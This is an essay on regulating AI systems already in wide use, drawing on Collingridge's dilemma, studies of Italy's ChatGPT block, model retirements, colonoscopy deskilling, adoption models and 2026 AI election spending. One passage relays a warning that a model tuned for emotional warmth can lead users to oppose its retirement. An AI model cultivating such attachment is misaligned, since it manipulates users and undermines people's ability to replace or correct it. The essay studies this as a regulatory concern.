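# Regulating AI systems that are already in wide use when the rules arrive

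## Why products already in use are a separate problem for regulators

Governments usually regulate a technology after people have begun to use it. Laws on air pollution, medicines and industrial chemicals all took effect in markets full of older products, so legislators had to decide how to treat old products as well as new ones. Legislators now face the same decision about artificial intelligence. An existing system here means an AI system or other product that someone already sells or uses on the day a new rule starts to apply.

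Suppose a legislature requires every AI model to pass an independent security test before the public may use it. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it was holding back its most advanced new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on security grounds, as Scribner (2026) reported in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*. If that model had failed the legislature's test, its release would have been delayed, and the delay would mostly have hurt OpenAI, because the public did not yet rely on the model. If a model that already runs ChatGPT failed the same test, strict enforcement would mean switching off something that hundreds of millions of people use every week, some of them for their jobs. Most of the people affected would have had no part in causing the security problem.

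AI products can gain hundreds of millions of users within a year, while rules for them are still being written. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. At its developer conference in late September, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and the company had 2.5 million business customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. ChatGPT would therefore have had a third more users by the time a bill drafted in February came to a vote in September. More than 100 million of the weekly users pay, as DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported in December, citing Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

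These figures probably overstate the number of people. OpenAI's researchers said in a 2025 study that they counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts the same way. Even if the true number is much lower, it would still be in the hundreds of millions. The bigger problem for a regulator is that a weekly count treats someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays the same as someone who now does their whole job through the service.

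### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of why late control is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, a society must know about them and be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are visible, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

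The philosopher Marvin Croy discusses Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could still have changed the car's design and use fairly easily, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were well known, but by then changing the car meant changing many other things as well.

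The process in between is entrenchment, the growth of habits, investments, connected systems and political support that makes a technology hard to change. Part of it is technical, because other technologies adapt to the first one and have to be altered along with it. Another part is political, and Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, gives the fullest account of it in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He describes regulators trying to catch up with products that firms have already deployed at scale, by which time economic and political interests are committed to their continued use. Forecasts can also add to entrenchment. Collingridge described energy planners who built enough supply to meet high predictions of demand. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand rose as predicted.

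Regulating early is also difficult, which is the other half of the dilemma. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) reviews two years of attempts to regulate AI capabilities that did not yet exist, and finds that such rules impose burdens immediately but bring benefits only later. Companies have to meet reporting duties at once, while few voters notice any improvement in their lives. Leicht adds that advocates who had emphasized the danger of AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when the evidence at the time suggested that the risk was still limited.

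Collingridge's answer was to rely less on prediction. He thought that people make decisions about a young technology in ignorance, so they should prefer decisions they can correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the damage is small, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. He called the expense of applying the remedy the "control cost". Where nobody can estimate it beforehand, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because society loses less if it has to abandon them. For similar reasons, he preferred many small units to a few large ones with long lead times and specialised infrastructure. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched, and accepted that this might occasionally force the reversal of a deep commitment.

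Collingridge admitted that this advice is costly to follow, and Croy thinks the cost undermines much of it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor it either. The cost of keeping a technology correctable is therefore unknown at the early stage, when making it correctable is easy. Croy suggests a modest change, which is to always keep some correctable options among those under development without insisting that all of them be correctable. This requires much less foresight. It also addresses a worry that Liebert and Schmidt raise in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), that Collingridge's criteria, applied strictly, could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

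A more basic objection is that regulation has worked better than the dilemma predicts. Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation in the United States and other industrial democracies and finds a good deal of success, much of it late. Regulators brought car emissions under control, for example, after manufacturers had put millions of polluting cars on the road. Parson argues that this is possible because new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Even when an engine is new, chemists already understand its exhaust. Regulation of civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded for a different reason. Rare accidents were poorly understood, but technically competent organisations ran a fairly small number of facilities and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle, so engineers could build in several layers of protection.

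Parson also replies that this record shows that late control is possible, but not that it is as easy as early control. Catching up counts as success only where the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible loss. Late control has also gone worst where the harm came about in a new way, where it depended on how people chose to use the technology, or where public debate had grouped many different things under one loose name. Parson puts artificial intelligence in the last of these groups. The reply seems right for AI in general, but a small number of capable companies run the most widely used AI services, which is one of the conditions that helped in aviation.

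In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser call the choice between acting in ignorance and acting too late a fallacy, because legislators can revise a rule as they learn more. They concede that agreement on regulation is hard to reach and that institutions tend to leave existing rules alone. They do not address the further difficulty that users make arrangements around a product while the original rule is in force. A parliament with the votes can amend its statute quickly, but the amendment does not make it easier for users to change those arrangements.

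### What exactly is in use

Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge never quite specified what he meant by "early" and "late". This omission matters for AI because one company's technology can be both at once. In one week of September 2026, OpenAI was keeping a flagship model from the public while running a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users. Whether a regulator is early or late depends on which part of the technology the rule covers.

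At least four things can be "in use". The first is the model, the trained program that turns a request into an answer. The second is the hosted service the company builds around the model, consisting of the computers, safety filters and connections through which people reach it. The third is a product that another firm builds on that service. The fourth is a workflow, the way an organisation arranges its staff and procedures around a product.

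A hypothetical insurer shows how the layers can be split among different companies. OpenAI's announcements that September included a tool called the Decisions API. (An API lets one company's software send requests to another's.) According to Scribner, a business gives the tool a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, and the AI picks one in real time. Suppose a software firm builds a claims-handling product on a service like this and sells it to the insurer, which then lets the product settle small claims without a human reading them.

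| Layer | In the insurer's case | A rule aimed at this layer | What such a rule can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The language model that picks an outcome | A security test for models released after a set date | Older models that still handle claims |
| Hosted service | The connection that carries each claim to the model | A duty to filter and log requests | The same model running on someone else's computers |
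| Product | The claims-handling software | Certification of insurance software | Staff who paste claims into a general chatbot |
| Workflow | The practice of rejecting small claims unread | A right to have a person review a rejection | A fault in the model that also affects other industries |

A rule can also be too broad. If a regulator bans the model outright, every product that depends on it stops working, including the harmless ones. The headline figures also give little information about the lower half of the table. Traffic through Google's API reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026 (a token is a word or a piece of one), up 40% in three months, according to Rijo. Some people who use the products behind that traffic may never have opened the Gemini app and may not know that they depend on a Google model.

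A provider is an organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work. In the example, the insurer is a deployer. OpenAI and the software firm are both providers, but they supply different things, which often causes confusion about who has which duties under a new rule. Models also differ in where they run. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can change it or switch it off. Anyone can download and keep the files of an open-weight model.

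Collingridge's control cost differs greatly between the two. A hosted model is cheap to fix technically, because the provider changes one system and every user gets the new version. The expense falls on the insurer using the model, which must test the replacement, rewrite its procedures and perhaps rehire the people who used to read claims. So a hosted model can be thoroughly entrenched even though it is easy to correct.

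The provider of an open-weight model cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator can order the provider to stop offering the files, but existing copies will keep working, so a rule can affect them only if it applies to the deployers. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises a general objection to Collingridge's advice, that a plan to reverse decisions later may come too late. The objection is debatable for hosted models, but it largely holds for model files already on thousands of private computers.

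### Four ways to treat an existing system

Whatever layer a rule addresses, its authors have four basic ways to treat the systems they find there.

- They can exempt the system, which leaves it outside the new rule wholly or for a time, as American air-pollution law did with many older coal plants.
- They can review it, which means that officials examine existing products against the new standard, one at a time or in groups, as happened to older medicines after the United States passed its 1962 drug law.
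- They can give it a deadline, so that it stays in use but must comply by a fixed date.
- They can withdraw it, which stops further supply and, if they add a recall, also takes back or disables what users already have.

In the example of the security test and the models that run ChatGPT, an exemption would mean that users notice nothing, but any security flaw would remain, and OpenAI would have a reason to keep the old models running, since only a replacement would have to be tested. A review would produce knowledge about the particular models, but somebody would have to decide whether they may keep running during the review, which may be slow. A deadline would give the insurer and the software firm time to prepare for a change, provided they believe the regulator will keep to the date. Withdrawal would remove the risk soonest for a hosted model, but users would have to make the whole adjustment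 at once.

Legislators can also combine these treatments across layers. For instance, they might give the provider six months to bring the model up to standard, give deployers two years to rebuild their procedures, and require withdrawal only if the model fails. To choose those periods sensibly, they would need to know what the insurer and others like it would do if the service stopped, and the adoption figures don't include that information.

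## Finding out who depends on a system and how much

Dependence on a system is what its users would lose without it, and user counts don't measure that. The counts also stop distinguishing between people once nearly everyone is a user. The share of British undergraduates who use AI in at least one way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026, according to surveys that Nawmi (2026) cites in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that frequency of use is the easiest aspect of reliance to measure but the least useful.

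Frequency of use can be a poor guide to dependence. In a small Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten frequent users of language models a questionnaire that scores practical dependence from 6 to 36. A student who used a model 11 to 15 times a day had the highest score, 30, while a content creator who used one more than 20 times a day had the lowest, 16. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but a regulator who ranked these two by use would wrongly conclude that the content creator was more dependent.

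Five measures come closer to what a regulator needs:

- Switching time is how long users need before they can do the same work as well by other means.
- The cost of substitutes includes the price of a replacement and the expense of testing it and retraining staff.
- Lost output is the work that people do late, do badly or don't do at all in the meantime.
- Lost skill is how much worse people now perform the task unaided than they did before they had the system.
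- Distress is the harm to people who have become attached to the system itself.

Surveys give rough answers to some questions about who depends on a system and how much. Interruptions in service give better evidence because researchers can observe what people do without the system.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The best-studied interruption began on March 31, 2023, when OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT after the country's data protection authority found that the service broke privacy law. Access resumed on April 28, after OpenAI added age checks and let people object to the use of their data for training. Because the block was sudden, covered one country, and happened for reasons unrelated to how much anyone's work depended on ChatGPT, economists could treat it as a natural experiment and compare changes in Italy with changes over the same days in similar countries.

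In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ChatGPT ban to study how much programmers depended on the system. They tracked about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of a release fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

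That figure depends on a small share of these users, since only about one in forty published a release on a typical day. Their total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly, and none of the measures did among users who listed no organisation.

The same paper has evidence on how people got round the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymising network, rose by almost a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers produced less because they were busy looking for ways around the block.

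A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before and after the block. They found no significant effect on output overall, although Italian users became less likely to close "issues", the bug reports and tasks attached to a project. Those with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the block. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them. They also point out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout.

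Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block over four months among 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. Productivity fell by 6.4% and take-up of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, which contradicts the 2024 result. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the study period. Programmers design, write, test and revise over weeks, so a four-day study can miss most of the effect.

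The estimates for this one block are a 50% fall, no overall change and a 6.4% fall. The 6.4% estimate seems the best guide for a regulator because it covers the whole month of the block. But it averages over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so regular users probably lost more.

Share prices give a different kind of estimate. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in the European Union and in Britain. It counted a firm as exposed if it belonged to an industry whose tasks ChatGPT could often do, such as information or professional services. During the block, shares in exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, after allowing for the corresponding gap among the matched firms. Shares in small and young firms also did about 7% worse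 than those in large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

The 9% may mostly reflect investors' fear of later regulation, because it is hard to explain by lost output. Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly have cut a firm's value by a tenth, and exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in the long-run prospects of such firms in Italy, perhaps because of uncertainty about privacy rules.

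The abstract of the journal version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts and does not mention exposed firms' share prices. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firm, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. This is better evidence of dependence than share prices, because both groups did the same job on the same company and only one had lost the tool.

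Bertomeu concluded that regulators should consult the people affected and weigh a ban's drawbacks against its benefits before imposing it, according to *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023). The advice is sound, but the Italian authority could not have had these figures in advance, because they came from the ban itself. A regulator who wants figures before a ban has to get them from smaller interruptions.

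### Outages and voluntary abstinence

ChatGPT had been out for four months when Italy blocked it, so all of these studies describe early dependence. More recent measurements cover shorter interruptions.

Some studies use ChatGPT outages to measure dependence. According to Singapore Management University's account of one such study, stock trading dropped about half an hour after an outage began, and more sharply for companies that had released news that day. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, compared five-minute intervals during and outside outages and found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. That average includes people who never use ChatGPT. An outage of an hour or two also mostly reveals reliance on ChatGPT for tasks that people can't postpone.

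Oh and colleagues tried a longer interruption. Their ten participants, most of them students, agreed to go without language models for four consecutive working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. They put off some tasks until the study ended and dropped others. They accepted lower standards in their writing, and they often underestimated how long work would take. A private English teacher had to rearrange her schedule and work overtime. But several participants said they understood their work better when they did it themselves, and two found that asking another person helped more than asking a model.

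Volunteers for such a study are probably less dependent than the people a regulator should worry about most. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. None of these studies follows an organisation through the lasting loss of an AI system, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude.

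### Attachment to a particular system

Some users would lose something that no substitute can restore. Luka advertises its companion app, Replika, as an AI friend, and about half of the app's users have described their Replika as a romantic partner. In 2023 the company removed erotic roleplay from the app worldwide. Replikas that had joined in before now replied with a request to change the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment on users' mental health and on their sense that the companion's identity had changed.

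The share of posts about mental health in Replika's forum on Reddit rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). This fivefold increase was statistically significant, but such posts still made up fewer than one in 150. People who post in a forum about their companion are also likely to be more attached to it than those who don't. The study shows that an update can cause distress, but it doesn't show how many of Replika's users felt it. The app remained available throughout, so a regulator who checked only for availability would have recorded no loss.

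OpenAI ran into the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling the new model cold and robotic. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who said they had cried all morning after the switch. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that in early 2026 the company announced GPT-4o's final retirement, with API access ending in February.

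*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts protesting the loss of a ChatGPT model. About 27% expressed attachment, such as companionship, and 6% combined attachment with practical dependence. Other complaints were commercial. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business", and paying customers objected that they could no longer choose their own tools. Because the percentages come from protest posts, they can't be projected onto ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

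Switching time and user distress usually move together, but they did not in the GPT-4o case. Some users were badly upset even though switching took almost no time, since the replacement appeared in the same window on the same day. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A regulator should count the distress as a harm of withdrawal and try to reduce it, for example by requiring notice. It should not treat the distress as evidence that the product is good for people, because a provider could then gain protection by making its product harder to leave.

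### Skills that fade

Professionals who use a tool every day may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to spot adenomas, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

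Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or very large. It persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Critics have focused on other changes between the two periods. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), argues that tired or hurried doctors could explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in procedures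 to Poland's suspension of its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists. The mix of patients may therefore have changed as well. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure stayed almost the same.

In a letter of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool fails. Three of the Polish study's authors replied in the same issue that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

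A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal, which was not a significant change. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

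The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured them, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. The Norwegian design is closer to the decision facing a regulator who is considering withdrawal. However, some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and the others may have gained skill just through practice.

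All 13 Norwegian doctors had also learned to work unaided before the trial began. A hospital's newer staff may never have learned to. The little evidence on them is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with AI did better on later quality measures, though the study assessed only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched across medicine for direct studies of how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it, and found only the Polish one.

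The Polish figures also suggest that a hospital can depend on a tool without having benefited from it. In the months after AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about three points higher than the 22.4% they now achieved without it, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before anyone had the tool, so AI seems to have brought no overall improvement. If the decline in skill is real, switching the tool off could do harm even if the hospital had gained nothing from it.

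### Why estimates run too high or too low

People with something to lose tend to overstate dependence. A provider that can show millions rely on its product has a strong argument for lenient treatment, and its user count may already be too high. Firms exaggerate too. As one check on their result, Bertomeu and colleagues measured exposure by how often a company mentioned AI in its annual report, but those mentions may reflect how the company wants to appear to investors more than how it works. Users often adapt faster than they expect. One participant in the Korean study normally switched from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot when she wanted another opinion, and the measure that had fallen most for Italian programmers returned to normal within days.

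But the speed of the Italian recovery is partly misleading, because people in Italy could use a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT, which was still running outside the country. If a regulator ordered OpenAI to shut down the model, a private network would not help and users would need a substitute. Studies of a local block therefore understate the effect of a withdrawal, especially if rival products would have to meet the same rule and might disappear at the same time.

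Short interruptions don't reveal some of the harm that a longer one would cause. People who expect a service to return can put off hard tasks until it does, as the Korean participants did. A firm that has laid off its claims handlers will seem fine during a two-hour outage but be in serious trouble after two months. Asking managers may not reveal this, because people who have stopped doing a task tend to forget how long it takes. People who depend on a model through another firm's product may not know that the question applies to them.

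A regulator should ask for evidence of what happens when the system is off, and for records of who could do the work before the system arrived and whether those people are still there.

### An inventory for one hospital tool

Suppose an emergency department has used an AI triage tool for three years. The tool reads the notes taken at arrival and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor, and a nurse confirms or changes the suggestion. A regulator is considering a new safety standard that the tool might fail. The figures below are invented, but a hospital could collect real ones in a few weeks.

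| What to find out | How the hospital can find out | Hypothetical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Software logs and staff lists | 200 patients a day, 40 triage nurses |
| Switching time | Check who did triage before the tool arrived | 16 nurses could switch today; 24 need ten supervised shifts each |
| Cost of substitutes | Quotes from other suppliers, plus a testing plan | Nine months to buy and test another tool |
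| Lost output | Timed shifts with the tool off | Two extra minutes per patient |
| Lost skill | Senior doctors regrade a sample of cases, old and new | Nurses miss 4% of urgent cases with the tool, 6% without it, and missed 4% before it arrived |
| Distress | Interviews with staff and patients | Some anxiety among newer nurses; most patients don't know the tool exists |

The shifts with the tool off carry some risk for patients, so a second nurse should see the tool's suggestions and step in if the first misses something serious. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI anyway, with separate records of how staff perform with and without it. The hospital should also list every system that uses the urgency score, such as software that assigns beds. This goes further than a register of AI systems in use, such as those US agencies publish.

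The regulator can now estimate the effects of different orders. Two extra minutes for each of 200 patients a day adds nearly seven hours of nursing, or about one more nurse per day. If 30 of the 200 patients are urgent, switching the tool off tonight would mean about four more missed urgent cases a week. Retraining 24 nurses takes 240 supervised shifts, which is 60 days if the department can supervise four a day. Two months' notice would therefore avoid most of the additional missed cases, if retraining brings the nurses back to their old standard. The hospital might ask for nine months to buy another tool, but it could manage without one after two months.

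## Deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence

The regulator in the hospital example can now estimate the cost of switching off the triage tool, but may still not know how much harm the tool does. Evidence on this can take years to accumulate, while nurses keep using the tool. Economists have studied whether to act before such evidence arrives. They reach different answers mainly because they assume different things about where the evidence comes from and whether a government can still act once it has the evidence.

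### When evidence comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows in advance whether or when a disaster will happen. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched can't switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's capabilities.

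In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. They start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain from doing so exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back and by the total loss from being stuck. The sectors with the least potential damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow, slowly to begin with and then faster as confidence grows.

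In an example where half the sectors would be stuck after a disaster, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. These delays depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so switching early gains almost nothing.

A faster-improving technology should take longer to spread because its potential damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little.

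Private firms would move faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Ideally, a government would tax each sector differently, but it may not know enough to set the rates. A simpler option, which they call a regulatory sandbox, lets sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and makes the most dangerous sectors wait until a set date.

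A regulator who arrives late can no longer make the adoption of general chatbots gradual, but may still be able to do so for particular uses. If half of a country's emergency departments already use AI triage, for example, the regulator could let them continue and stop the other half from installing it until there is better evidence. No more hospitals would then risk adopting a system that is hard to remove.

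All of this assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman say they built this assumption into their model mostly for simplicity.

### When evidence comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) replaces that assumption. Its model has two periods, and a government chooses how widely people use AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the government's chance of finding out before the second period equals the first-period level of use, as a share of full adoption. The government therefore learns nothing if nobody uses AI in the first period, and knows for certain whether AI is harmful if everybody does.

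Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also does harm of 3 in each period if AI turns out to be harmful. If the government could learn nothing from use, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below one in three. Suppose the chance is 35%. Full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.05, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that AI is safe and will bring a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected gain over both periods is 0.60. The government should therefore adopt AI everywhere despite the small expected loss at first, provided it can withdraw AI if it proves harmful.

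If it can't withdraw AI, it should start with partial use:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first step without learning | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Full use | Full use | About 58% of full use |
| 35% | No use | Full use | About 46% of full use |

When adopting AI is permanent, the chance to learn makes an optimistic government more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one more willing to adopt it. A very pessimistic government should still not adopt it.

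Gans calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because it doesn't require real-world use of the technology. Regulators already rely on testing before sale for medicines and many physical products. Such testing works less well when a product changes how people behave. In schools, for example, generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but over time it might also give them new ways to learn. The colonoscopy studies support Gans on this point. Researchers could look for fading skills only because doctors had used AI on real patients for months.

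Discovery is automatic in Gans's model, but in practice somebody has to look for the evidence. A hospital that kept no separate figures for colonoscopies done without AI could not have noticed the decline the Polish researchers found, however many patients it treated. Widespread use of a system is therefore a reason to wait only if somebody is collecting the evidence.

Both models also treat the ability to reverse adoption as fixed. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a set probability of being unable to reverse it, and Gans compares fully reversible adoption with irreversible adoption. Gans mentions the concern that AI will concentrate political power but does not include it in the analysis.

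### When the industry gains political power

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, accepts that people learn about AI by using it, but adds that an industry gains political power as its market grows. The growth that produces evidence of harm can therefore also give firms the power to block a rule. Callander describes a race in which policymakers try to learn which rule is right before the industry is strong enough to stop it. This is a political explanation for the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to control by the time its harms are known.

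In Callander's account, an industry is powerful if it is organised and can deliver votes to politicians, directly or indirectly. Its ability to do so depends on four things:

- Numbers are the voters who work in the industry or in the firms that supply it and buy from it.
- Message is how sympathetic the public is to the industry.
- Money pays for donations and campaigns.
- Location, which Callander calls coverage, is whether the industry's voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count.

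A large market doesn't guarantee all of these. A company with a billion users and a few thousand employees may have plenty of money but few voters whose jobs depend on it. Callander also gives little weight to opinion polls, following the economist Mancur Olson. Politicians can safely ignore public opinion on an issue if it won't change how people vote.

Political power can also lock in a technical approach. The first firms in a market are usually the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that favour their own technology. Later firms expect this, so they copy the established approach, and nobody finds out whether a different one would have been safer. Suppose the leading AI companies persuaded a legislature to write its security test around their kind of language model. A safer system with a different design might fail the test, so investors would have little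 reason to fund it.

An early choice can have a similar effect without any lobbying. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power after the Second World War. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But light-water reactors went into nuclear submarines, and private companies then invested in the same design for power stations.

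Callander proposes two remedies. The first is to stop market power from turning into political power, mainly by giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry grows strong. In the United States, the Senate's supermajority rule would then make it hard for the industry's allies to overturn the agency's decisions. The industry might still capture the agency, but Callander thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would reduce that risk. A more modest alternative is to decide early which existing agency is in charge, so that firms can't shop around for the friendliest one.

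The second remedy is to shape the industry so that the sources of political power don't end up in the same firms. For instance, a government could separate the parts of the industry that have the most money from those that have many employees and a popular message. Callander hopes that rival firms would then reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby against one another. This may be too hopeful, because Callander also cites earlier work with Li in which more market competition made it harder for a government to learn what firms knew about potential harms.

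Callander's chapter is an argument rather than a formal model, and it offers little evidence that AI is following this path. Its cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The 2026 elections are a better test because AI companies and their investors took part directly.

### AI money and state laws in 2026

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors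 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

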